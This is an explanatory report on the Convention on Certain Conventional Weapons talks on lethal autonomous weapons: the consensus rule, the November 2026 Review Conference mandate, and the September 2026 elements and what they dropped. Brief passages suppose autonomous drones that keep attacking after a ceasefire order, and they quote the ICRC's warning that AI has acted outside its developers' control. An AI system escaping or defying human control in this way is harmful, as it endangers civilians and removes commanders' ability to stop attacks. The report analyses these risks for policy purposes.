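# Would an autonomous weapons agreement under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons reduce strategic risk?

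## What is the CCW, and what was it asked to do about autonomous weapons by 2026?

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers and napalm, because of their effects on soldiers or civilians. Since 2014 its member states have held talks on lethal autonomous weapon systems ("autonomous weapons"), which can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked governments to conclude a binding treaty on such weapons by 2026. Governments missed that deadline. In November 2026 they agreed only that experts should draw up an instrument, and they have not yet decided whether it will be legally binding.

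Most supporters of such an instrument want it to protect civilians. Whether it would also make war between states, or nuclear war, less likely is a separate question.

### A framework and five protocols

The United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980) has eleven articles, which cover procedures such as joining, leaving and amending it. Its prohibitions are in annexed protocols, and states can add another when they think a new kind of weapon needs one. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, summarises the five adopted so far. Protocol I bans weapons that injure mainly through fragments X-rays cannot detect. Protocol II, which the parties tightened in 1996, restricts mines and booby traps. Protocol III forbids attacks on civilians with incendiary weapons, Protocol IV bans lasers designed to blind permanently, and Protocol V deals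 with unexploded and abandoned munitions left after a war.

A state that joins the CCW must accept at least two protocols and may decline the rest. A new protocol takes effect six months after the twentieth state accepts it, and it binds only the states that do. Under Article 7, a protocol applies between states that have accepted it, and towards a state that hasn't only if that state agrees to apply it too. So a protocol on autonomous weapons could enter into force among twenty small countries without applying to a war between two large countries that hadn't accepted it. A state can leave on a year's notice, but if it is fighting a war when the year runs out, its obligations last until the conflict ends.

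The CCW applies only to armed conflict. The 1980 text covered wars between states and some wars of national liberation. In 2001 the parties extended it to internal wars, such as those between a government and rebels. The United Nations' amended text of the 1980 convention still excludes riots and "isolated and sporadic acts of violence", which keeps ordinary policing out. It also lets the drafters of any later protocol choose a different scope. The extension applies only to states that accept it, and 88 of the 128 parties had done so by March 2025, according to UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*. The largest military powers have accepted it, China in 2003, Russia in 2007 and the United States in 2009, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to Article I of the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions*. Israel and Pakistan do not appear on the Dutch list,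 although Israel declared on joining the CCW that it would apply the treaty to internal conflicts.

The CCW's main attraction as a place to regulate autonomous weapons is its membership. Its 128 members, called High Contracting Parties, include every state with nuclear weapons except North Korea. Iran is not a member either. China and the Soviet Union joined in 1982 and the United States in 1995, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection.

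Verification is the CCW's weak point, and governments knew it from the start. On signing, China complained that the treaty had no provision for supervising or verifying violations, "thus weakening its binding force". France and Italy regretted the same gap. West Germany had proposed a committee of experts to check alleged violations, but the negotiators could not agree on it. In 2017, the Arms Control Association's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) At a Glance* still described the treaty as having no verification or enforcement. The parties created what they called a compliance mechanism in 2006. The ICRC's *1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* describes it as meetings on compliance when the parties want them, duties to legislate and to instruct the armed forces, and a pool of experts who can help a state meet its obligations. It gives nobody a right to inspect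 another country's weapons. The lack of inspections matters more for a rule meant to reassure a rival than for one an army applies to itself.

### The consensus rule

CCW parties decide by consensus, which in practice means that a proposal passes if no party objects. Any single government can therefore block a text, though this is not quite a unanimity rule, because a government that dislikes a text can let it through by staying silent.

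The consensus rule rests more on habit than on law. Article 8 requires only that states adopt new protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", and the delegates of 1980 adopted the Convention without a vote. Rosert (2021) explains in *Majorities, Not Consensus* that they did so because they could not agree on how to vote. The UN's Office of Legal Affairs advised in 1995 that this failure to decide set no rule for the future and that the parties could choose another procedure. Tim Caughley, a fellow at the UN's disarmament research institute, pointed out in a post for Disarmament Insight (2011) that the rules of procedure never use the word "consensus", but accepted that a new protocol needs it.

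In practice, the parties have nonetheless made decisions by consensus. They examine the treaty and decide on new work at Review Conferences, normally every five years. At the second, in 2001, the president stated for the record that they had "proceeded on the basis of consensus" and had never taken a vote (United Nations, *Final Document*, 2001).

Countries can also use the veto on decisions much smaller than adopting a treaty. In November 2024 Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure for the annual meeting unless the other parties restricted what observers could do there, so delegates met informally, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting made informal due to Russia's objections to civil society* (2024). Human Rights Watch's *Countering Consensus through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021) describes how a few countries stopped the Sixth Review Conference in 2021 from making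 progress on either incendiary or autonomous weapons. Both organisations campaign for a binding treaty and their accounts reflect that, but countries can block decisions in the way they describe.

By early September 2026, 70 of the 128 CCW parties had backed negotiations on the text the experts were considering, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Under consensus, a majority has political weight but no legal effect. Rosert wants a two-thirds vote as a fallback when consensus fails, but that would require 86 parties, so the 70 would still have fallen short.

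One argument for the consensus rule is that states are more likely to comply with a norm they agreed to, as Rosert concedes. Another is that limits on autonomous weapons would do little for relations between the countries building them if those countries were left out. But the rule also means that these countries can limit an agreement to what they were willing to do anyway.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

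The CCW is part of international humanitarian law, which governs the use of force during an armed conflict, including whom and what a side may attack. That law applies to both sides, whoever started the war. The CCW's protocols turn two of its general bans, on indiscriminate weapons and on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, into detailed rules for specific weapons. The autonomous weapons talks rely more on the principles that govern individual attacks.

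Suppose a commander wants to destroy a rocket launcher parked beside a bakery. Distinction requires the attacker to aim only at military targets, so the launcher is a lawful target and the bakery and its customers are not. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. A strike that would be allowed when the street is empty may therefore be forbidden when forty people are queuing for bread. Precautions are practical steps such as confirming that the target is a launcher, choosing a smaller warhead, waiting until the shop shuts, and calling off the attack if a queue forms.

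An autonomous weapon makes this arrangement harder to apply because the person who launches it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when. If it searches a district for launchers for two hours, the queue may form after the commander has judged the street. Much of the diplomacy has been about how much "human judgement and control", in the CCW's phrase, the law requires in such a case.

### From the first mandate to the 2026 deadline

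The parties took up the subject in 2013, when they told the chair of their annual meeting to convene informal talks among experts. Three rounds followed between 2014 and 2016 (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). The Fifth Review Conference then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in November 2017. Every party can attend, other states and organisations can also take part, and the group adopts its reports by consensus, as other CCW bodies do.

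The Group of Governmental Experts produced an early list of guiding principles, ten in 2018 and an eleventh in 2019, which the parties endorsed that November, according to UNODA's *Meetings of the Group of Governmental Experts*. The principles affirm that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. The eleventh adds that human-machine interaction should ensure lawful use, but none of the principles created a new prohibition.

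After that the work stalled. Governments had been arguing since 2018 over the same four options: a binding instrument, a political declaration, more study of how existing law applies, or no further legal measures because existing law is enough. In 2021 the group could not agree on how to record its deliberations, so the chair attached a summary instead. By May 2023 the group had agreed that states should limit the types of target these weapons engage and the duration and scope of their operations.

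In November 2023 the parties gave the group the more practical task of formulating, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Elements are parts of an agreement, such as a definition, prohibitions and duties, but not a text ready to sign. The final phrase let governments work on the text for years without conceding that the result would bind them. Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, who chaired the group, put forward successive drafts, known as the "rolling text", and the group adopted a set of elements on 4 September 2026.

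The 2026 deadline for a treaty came from UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric, not from that mandate. In October 2023, a month before the parties agreed the mandate, the two called on world leaders to negotiate a legally binding instrument and "to conclude such negotiations by 2026", according to UN News' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Neither can compel a state to act. Governments met the smaller request, for a set of elements, but not the call for a treaty.

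Guterres and Spoljaric renewed the appeal on 25 August 2026 in a statement published by the ICRC. They wrote that the risks had intensified and that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", meaning letting machines target people on their own. They named the Review Conference in November as the clearest path to a negotiation. They now asked states only to begin negotiations, which in 2023 they had wanted finished by 2026. They did not seek a blanket ban, and neither the UN nor the Red Cross had confirmed that anyone had used such weapons in battle, as ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* noted. The conference closed on 21 November without an agreement. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported that governments had opened a path towards one.

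### Strategic risk

Both appeals are mainly about protecting people in armed conflict. The 2026 statement also touches briefly on strategic risk when it mentions a race towards greater autonomy and weapons that "make it easier to wage war". Strategic risk is the danger that war between states starts or widens, that a state uses nuclear weapons, or that weapons act beyond human control on a large scale.

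Escalation is a rise in the scale or intensity of a conflict, whether or not anyone intends it. Suppose two navies are shadowing each other in a disputed strait in peacetime. One side's uncrewed boat misclassifies a sharp turn by the other side's patrol vessel as an attack run and fires. This is an unintended engagement, because the boat's operators did not mean to attack anything. The patrol vessel's captain cannot know that and shoots back. By evening, both governments are deciding whether to send more ships.

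Autonomous weapons may lead to nuclear use less directly. Suppose that in a conventional war, one side sends autonomous aircraft to hunt for air-defence radars, and one of the radars they destroy also gives warning of incoming missiles. The government that lost it now has a gap in its missile warning, and perhaps only minutes to decide whether a nuclear strike is on its way.

The danger of losing control of autonomous drones depends a lot on how many are affected. One drone that fails to respond to a recall order is an accident, but if ten thousand drones run the same software, a single fault or network intruder could keep all of them attacking after their own commanders have ordered a ceasefire.

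The states that wrote the CCW also hoped for détente, an end to the arms race and confidence between states, as they wrote in its preamble. But the protocols are about injuries to people, and a rule that prevents those injuries does not necessarily prevent a war. The strike on the radar could satisfy every principle of humanitarian law, since a radar is a military target and there may be no civilian within ten kilometres of it. An autonomous weapon that kills civilians queuing for bread in a civil war causes exactly the kind of harm the CCW exists to prevent, but it may not bring any two nuclear powers closer to fighting.

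The two kinds of harm sometimes share a cause. A weapon that cannot tell a bus from a troop carrier may well misidentify a patrol boat too, and a rule that kept it out of service would help in both cases. Any reduction in strategic risk from an agreement about targeting would have to come largely from overlaps like this.

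## What did the November 2026 Review Conference decide, and how?

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended before dawn on Saturday the 21st. The Group of Governmental Experts had drawn up elements of an instrument between 2024 and 2026, and the conference gave it until 2028 to write the instrument itself. Governments could not agree on whether the instrument should be legally binding, so they asked the group to recommend an answer.

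### The mandate

The experts' task is "to elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The instrument must set out the principles and requirements of international humanitarian law that apply to autonomous weapons, and how states should put them into practice. As in 2023, the parties added that the work does not prejudge the instrument's nature, and the decision does not use the word "negotiate". The fullest account of the terms is 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report that draws on the final document UNODA posted as adopted.

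The experts must consider how existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, what would help states implement it, and whether it needs codifying or developing. Their report must then recommend the instrument's legal nature and form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. A protocol is therefore still possible under this mandate, but the expert group would have to recommend it by consensus, and the parties would then have to adopt it by consensus.

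The group will meet in Geneva for ten days a year, in 2027 from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September. The chair will brief the parties at their annual meeting, held from 10 to 12 November 2027, and the group will submit its report to the 2028 annual meeting. The parties estimated that ten days of meetings would cost $348,700, and they added one full-time post to the treaty's support unit.

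The conference also formally endorsed the elements of September 2026, according to 日本時事新聞, and the experts will build the instrument on them. Endorsement probably makes the elements harder to reopen, though it does not make them law. A government that wants to remove one must now argue against a text it has allowed to pass twice, first in the expert group and then at the conference.

The conference failed to complete much of its ordinary business. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. They left the preamble out of their final declaration because they disagreed about it, and they could not formally review how the treaty and its protocols were working. The final document does not name the objectors or give their reasons, but the dispute over the agenda had begun in public the week before.

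### The quarrel over observers

That quarrel was about Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The European Union has attended CCW meetings as an observer since 1995, and in recent years it has often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion. On 12 and 13 November Russia tried to limit these statements at two annual meetings, one on explosive remnants of war and the other on mines and booby traps. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that Russia refused to accept the agenda or the rules of procedure unless the other parties restricted when observers could speak. Both meetings ended without an agreed agenda.

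Russia accused the EU of abusing its observer status to "politicise the discussion". It wanted all observers, including campaign groups, to speak in a single slot at the end of the day and in "a non-politicised manner". If any party complained that an observer had broken this condition, the whole slot would have to stop. Ireland, which held the EU presidency, called the plan "a prospective veto" over what observers say. Germany and other EU members objected that one delegation would be taking over powers that belong to the conference president. The United States also opposed the Russian conditions, although, like Russia, it opposed a binding treaty.

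On the Monday, Russia blocked the Review Conference's agenda too, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Russia had used the same tactic at the 2024 annual meeting. The 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, and its Ugandan president had taken the job on the understanding that it would be short.

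Delegates discussed autonomous weapons without an agreed agenda and worked on the text of the mandate in a closed meeting, although Løvold had warned that the five days could pass without any discussion of substance. But the dispute took up time. Whether or not Russia intended it, the dispute also gave the other delegations good reason to think Russia would let a third meeting fail over a treaty, since it had just let two fail over speaking slots.

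### One year, two years or five

Governments came to Geneva with three main plans for the experts' next mandate.

On 22 October, fifty states, including Ireland, Brazil, France and Germany, called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting. Britain did not join them. The fastest proposal came in a working paper of 13 November, in which Ireland, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked for 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol within a year, in time for the 2027 annual meeting. They argued that governments should settle their remaining disagreements while negotiating, instead of repeating the same discussion. About a dozen states supported the one-year deadline.

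A slower plan, which circulated as a conference document, was also meant to produce a protocol. It allowed 15 days a year, with a draft due by the 2028 annual meeting. A clear majority backed it early in the week, and it became the text that delegates argued over.

The United States wanted a non-binding text instead of a protocol. In a working paper of 4 November, it argued that governments could revise such a text as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions, used properly, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. It proposed a five-year mandate, with a first version of the text by the end of 2029 and a report to the next Review Conference in 2031.

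The American point about speed has some force, since a protocol could not take effect until twenty states accepted it. But the proposed timetable removed much of that advantage, because the first version would have come a year or more after either draft protocol. A text that is easy to revise is also easy to abandon, which may not matter much to an army that wants guidance for its own officers but matters a lot to a government that wants to know what a rival's weapons will do in a crisis.

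The adopted mandate takes its 2028 deadline from the slower protocol plan and its ten meeting days a year from the American plan. This leaves the experts very little time, with only 20 days of meetings before their report is due. The seven countries had wanted 25 days for their draft, the slower protocol plan would have allowed 30, and the American plan would have allowed about 30 before its first version.

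### Counting the supporters

Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign for a treaty, counted 98 states in favour of one in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. This was the campaign's own tally of governments' positions, and the conference did not vote on the question. Swissinfo reported that week that nearly 100 countries had spoken in favour of negotiations, and the Guardian reported that more than 100 had been pushing for a new law.

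The 98 is not directly comparable with the campaign's earlier figure. In an August briefing, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted just over 70 states, 66 of them CCW parties, that had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. A government can want a binding instrument without liking that draft, so the difference between the two numbers does not mean that nearly thirty governments changed their minds in three months.

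If all 98 were parties to the CCW, they would make up 77% of its members, above Rosert's two-thirds threshold of 86. They would fall short if more than twelve of them were not parties.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The detailed record of the drafting comes from *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), published by Lex International, an organisation that follows the talks. Løvold favours a treaty and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors. The last version in this account matches the wording that the Guardian reported. The table gives the versions in order.

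| When | The experts would... | ...and the result would be |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | negotiate | a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | a "protocol", or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | negotiate | a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | negotiate | a "protocol" |
| Later that night | negotiate | an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol" |
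| Later still | negotiate | an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "negotiate, by consensus" | "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus" | "an instrument" |

On Thursday the operative parts of the text were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording they have not agreed on. One bracketed alternative, "consider and formulate", came from the 2023 mandate, quoted in UN (2025). Accepting it would have given the experts much the same instructions again. Delegates were also arguing over what a protocol would contain. Under the draft, it would now mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary".

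Nobody seemed to know how Friday's "framework protocol" would fit under a treaty that is itself a framework. That evening The Straits Times reported that negotiators were considering a non-binding deal (*Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline*, 2026).

During the night, supporters of a treaty gave up its binding force in stages. While the text still contained a "presumption of a protocol", a government that wanted something weaker would have had to argue against that default. The next version removed this presumption. By 2:00 the text left the question of legal force for later, but it kept the verb "negotiate" and a promise that the instrument would include "prohibitions and restrictions".

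Russia reportedly objected to both. The head of its delegation had reportedly said Moscow had given no instructions to agree to "negotiations" of any kind. By 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. The session ended just before 5am, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), again summarising the Guardian.

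Deleting the reference to prohibitions or restrictions may matter more than deleting "negotiate", which got most of the attention afterwards. Russia objected to the reference even though it describes the purpose of the CCW, whose full name begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions". Without it, the experts could fulfil their mandate with a text that restates existing law, lists some good practice and forbids nothing new.

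The large majority gave way partly because it had much more to lose from a failed conference than Russia, which did not want a negotiation. The experts' mandate ran out at the end of 2026, so if the conference had agreed nothing, supporters would have had neither a negotiation nor an expert group. In that position, supporters revise each draft to bring it closer to what the least willing government will accept, until that government stops objecting, and it makes little difference how many countries are on the other side.

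The opponents made concessions, though. The United States had asked for an explicitly non-binding text and five years to work on it, but had to accept a two-year mandate that keeps a protocol possible. Supporters could also block consensus, and they would have had little reason to agree to a mandate that ruled out a treaty.

Accounts differ on who was responsible. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, wrote that Russia had blocked formal negotiations. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the watered-down result to large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. The specific objections that Løvold reports from the last hours came from Russia. The chief American complaint had been that the draft committed states to a binding result. That commitment was gone by then, so the United States might have accepted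 the 2:00 version, but there is no way to tell because no other government needed to object once Russia had refused.

None of the wordings in Løvold's account mentions escalation, nuclear systems or stability between states. Delegates may have raised these subjects in the closed meeting or in working papers, but the mandate, as 日本時事新聞 describes it, does not include them. The two sides disagreed about how far the instrument should go beyond existing humanitarian law, but both assumed that humanitarian law was the subject. The experts could therefore spend their 20 days on when a commander must be able to stop an attack, without discussing what happens when two countries' autonomous boats meet in a disputed strait.

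### Progress, or an empty agreement?

The Swiss foreign ministry welcomed the mandate as "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament", in a release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). A Swiss ambassador, Julien Thöni, had presided over the conference, so the ministry was partly assessing its own country's work. Its praise had some basis, since the new mandate covers an instrument, whereas the earlier one covered only elements of one. Ziegler also quotes a Swissinfo report that called the result a "minimal consensus".

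On 21 November the ICRC expressed regret that states had missed an opportunity to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate, but it called the overwhelming majority in favour a strong signal. Its statement came closer than the mandate does to addressing strategic risk, warning that AI had been shown capable of acting outside the control of its developers and users. The ICRC also renewed its call for a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people.

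Campaigners were angrier. In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, called the outcome "an empty agreement that will drag out discussions for years" and urged governments to take the issue to another forum. He also said autonomous weapons were already killing civilians, which neither the UN nor the Red Cross had confirmed when they renewed their appeal in August. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, called the result a "damp squib" and said it cast doubt on whether the CCW was still a workable place to negotiate.

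The experts have to produce a text by a fixed date and take a position on its legal status, so Tegmark's complaint that states had agreed "to just talk about the issue" is exaggerated. The word "empty" is closer to the truth, because the mandate does not require the text to prohibit anything.

Supporters lost less that night than it may seem, because Russia could still have blocked the finished treaty in 2028 even if the words "negotiate" and "protocol" had survived. But governments would have settled what they were trying to write. They must now draft rules without knowing whether the rules will bind them. A government that expects a political declaration may accept strong language because it would not legally bind it, and then try to weaken that language if the text starts to look like a treaty. A government that fears a treaty has reason to keep the language weak from the first session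 in March.

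## What do the elements agreed in September 2026 say?

The September 2026 elements fill about twenty numbered paragraphs of the expert group's final report. They describe what an autonomous weapon is, confirm that humanitarian law applies to it, and require human judgement and control over its use. They also call on states to review and test these weapons, and provide that people remain responsible for what the weapons do. Most of this restates existing law or sets out good practice. In the last two days of talks, negotiators dropped several stricter clauses, including a requirement that the weapons be predictable and reliable. As far as the public record shows, no paragraph deals with escalation, nuclear weapons or stability between states.

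The official report is document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post by the lawyer Aurel Sari on the blog EJIL: Talk!, quotes the report's definition word for word. The other paragraphs are reconstructed here from earlier drafts, the chair's explanations and delegations' statements. The UN transcribes those statements by speech recognition and does not treat the transcripts as official records, so a verb or paragraph number may be slightly off.

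### The drafts and their verbs

The group's chair, In den Bosch, introduced the rolling text in 2024 and kept revising it until the group's last week. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contained wording on which the group had "provisionally found consensus", with the usual proviso that nothing was agreed until everything was. He issued a new version on 5 June 2026 and copied it into a draft final report on 7 July, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the last session's opening meeting. He circulated more suggestions in August and a revised report on 3 September, the second-last day of the session.

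Late on 4 September he suspended the formal meeting and proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a conference run past its deadline. Delegates resumed work at 7:30 that evening. That may be why AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) dated the agreement to Saturday, 5 September, although the report is dated Friday.

Much of the argument was about verbs. In the December text, "it is prohibited" introduces a ban, "must" usually introduces a legal duty, and "should" introduces good practice. One paragraph said that states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that no army could use lawfully. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it is the verb used in treaties and so implied one. The chair feared that "should" would make existing duties look optional. On 3 September he removed the paragraph, which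 was the text's only ban on making or selling such weapons, and left the matter to future negotiations, according to the United Nations transcript for that day. Austria, Brazil and Belgium said they regretted the decision.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Paragraph 25 describes an autonomous weapon as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". It must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" lethally "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Diplomats call this a characterization instead of a definition because governments can still change it, a right reserved in a subparagraph.

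Governments had argued for years about what to include. The Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* lists three of the disputes: whether to cover defensive systems already in service, what role a human operator must play, and whether to distinguish lethal from non-lethal weapons.

The condition about loss of life was a late addition, absent from both the December text and a later formula from the chair that Sari (2026) quotes in a working paper. Before the group adopted the new wording, in den Bosch explained for the record that "is capable of" governs everything after it, including the manner of engagement, according to the United Nations transcript. A missile that could kill a crew therefore counts even when fired at an unstaffed radar, while a radio jammer that could not kill anyone probably doesn't. He added that the group had considered and not adopted proposals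 based on a system's purpose or primary function. Those proposals could have let a government exempt a weapon by describing it as defensive.

The same explanation dealt with how much a human can decide in advance. If a commander sends a drone to attack any tank it finds in a valley, the drone is an autonomous weapon, because the commander has chosen only a category of target and the drone selects the individual tanks. If the commander has instead located a particular column of tanks and sends the drone against it, a human has determined a "specific group" of targets, which apparently takes the drone outside the characterization. This distinction will be hard to apply in the field, because the column may have scattered among other vehicles by the time the drone arrives, and the drone would then have to identify which tanks were in the column.

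Ireland and Colombia treated the chair's explanation as part of what had been agreed when delegations reviewed the result a week later. But he gave it orally, so a government that dislikes it could argue that it agreed only to the written text.

Sari objects mainly to the phrase "operating together". Earlier drafts used "integrated combination" or "functionally integrated" components, which limited the system to parts that the weapon needs to work. Sari gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. Under that wording, the station would not have been part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without the data. The chair said the new phrase had the same meaning and that delegations were less likely to interpret it in different ways. Sari doubts that the meaning is the same, because parts can operate together without having been designed as one weapon.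 In a modern network, one sensor may find a target, a second may confirm it and the closest launcher may fire, and all three may be different for the next target.

Sari also thinks that the word "capable", read literally, could cover sensors and software merely because they might contribute to an attack. The chair's wording is a little less open to this reading than Sari suggests, because the whole combination has to be capable of the attack, and a sensor cannot attack anything alone. But a government still has to know which components belong to a weapon before it can test the weapon or review its legality, and in a network like this those components may change from one strike to the next.

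### Humanitarian law and the prohibitions

The next paragraphs confirm that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. In the December version, they also say that the law places duties on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". These statements of law impose no new duties. On 3 September the chair removed a reference to technology from one of them, because some rules concern particular weapons and do not apply to others.

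Another change of wording may have more effect. The December text called for compliance with "international law, in particular IHL" (international humanitarian law). The chair and Brazil described the adopted requirement as compliance with international law "applicable in armed conflict". A reader could stretch the December phrase more easily than the new one to cover the UN Charter's rules on when a state may use force at all.

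The December text had three bans on use. One covered weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise cannot be used lawfully, and another covered attacks on civilians and civilian property. Both repeat rules that every army must already follow. The remaining ban covered any autonomous weapon whose effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. The ICRC saw this as a way to implement the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks, but it was the ban best suited to autonomous weapons because it dealt directly with uncertainty about what they will hit.

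The July draft kept that ban as paragraph 32, but the adopted text doesn't contain it. At a preparatory meeting the week after the text was adopted, Brazil complained that the final version did not even recognise a duty that existing law already imposes. The transcript of that meeting is the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

Delegations at that meeting disagreed about how much of the other bans was left. France found "clear prohibitions" in the text, Brazil called the language diluted, and Cuba said negotiators had eliminated prohibitions on use. In a statement on the last day, Türkiye listed paragraphs 31 and 32, which contained the bans in the July draft, among those that use "must". Negotiators may have turned the bans into statements of what each state must do under law that already binds it. That could explain why France still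 saw prohibitions in the text and Cuba did not.

### Human judgement and control

In the December text, "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep the use and effects of autonomous weapons lawful. According to delegations, the adopted text drops "context-appropriate" and refers to "control and human judgment". The chair called this a requirement. Italy said that humans may exercise control directly or indirectly. On that reading, an army could count the limits it set before launch as control.

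The December text then listed five measures that states "should" take:

- operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations and with due regard for ethics;
- keep the effects predictable enough to control, by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
- prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention;
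- make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself;
- confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

The restriction to military objects had gone by July. The reference to ethics went later, as Ireland, Panama and Cuba all complained.

The limits on targets, duration and area probably survived in some form. The experts had agreed to a version of them in 2023, and on 3 September the chair said that one of the measures now essentially followed the 2023 wording. No delegation listed the limits among the provisions it had lost. But the limits were always loose. The December text set no figures, so a government could let a weapon search a thousand square kilometres for a week and still say it had limited both the area and the duration.

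The rule on mission parameters has a clearer history. Mission parameters are the instructions a human sets before launch, such as where to search and what to attack. The rule called for a human to authorise changes to them, and the December wording mentioned changes made through "real-time machine learning". The rule was still in the draft late on 4 September, when Türkiye put its reading of it on record before the final break. Negotiators must have dropped it that evening, because a week later Norway listed it among the measures missing from the adopted text, and France mentioned the same gap. Of all the measures on the list, it was the most closely related to the worry that weapons could escape human control.

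Nobody reported that the deactivation measure was dropped either, so it probably survived. The words "and/or" made the December version weaker than it looks, because a weapon set to destroy itself after six hours would have satisfied the measure even if its commander had no way to call it back after one hour.

The United States said the paragraphs on control and judgement reflected "critical advances in our collective thinking". The ICRC said the report restated general rules and did not give developers and users specific operational guidance. A week earlier, the ICRC had praised the draft for including such guidance and urged states to keep it, so its disappointment is good evidence of how much detail the text lost that week.

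### Testing, legal review and accountability

Another group of paragraphs covers the period before deployment and the rest of a weapon's life. In December, all of the measures in this group were things that states "should" do: review whether a weapon is lawful, test it in realistic simulations, train its operators and commanders, and reduce both bias in its data and "automation bias", the tendency of people to trust a machine too readily.

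The paragraph on legal review seems to have changed from "should" to "must", one of the few places where the text became stronger. Türkiye listed it among the paragraphs that use "must", but said that each state would carry out reviews according to its own obligations. Many states are required to review new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 agreement on protecting war victims. Türkiye has not joined that agreement, so on its own reading the stronger verb adds nothing to its existing obligations.

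The December text also included a request that states review later changes that significantly affect how a weapon finds and attacks targets. This would have mattered for weapons that run on software, because an army can approve a drone in March and install new target-recognition software in April that may make it behave quite differently. Ireland and France reported that the request had been removed. The United States said the group had lacked the time to agree when and how states should review such changes.

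By the night of 4 September, the text no longer mentioned predictability or reliability. Paragraph 39(c) of the July draft had required a weapon's functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets to be "adequately predictable and reliable". It also asked that people be able to trace and explain what the weapon had done. Some delegations objected that predictability and reliability were not agreed terms of humanitarian law and had no shared meaning. On 3 September the chair tried to keep the clause by explaining the terms, and Armenia welcomed the safeguards on reliability. Brazil said that every earlier version had included both terms, but neither appears in the December draft.

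The word "adequately" leaves much to the judgement of the government doing the testing, and the clause would not have let anyone else check the results. But it would have given a military lawyer a reason to ask for failure rates before approving a weapon. The adopted text has a milder requirement, which the chair summarised as ensuring that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. He had softened this requirement too, as an earlier version called for ensuring that people do understand them.

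The last group of paragraphs deals with accountability. States, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible for their decisions and cannot transfer that responsibility to a machine. Under the December text, states "must" ensure individual accountability, prevent and punish violations, and have effective ways to investigate incidents. On 3 September the chair reduced one of these paragraphs to its main point, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". France said afterwards that how to implement accountability still needed work.

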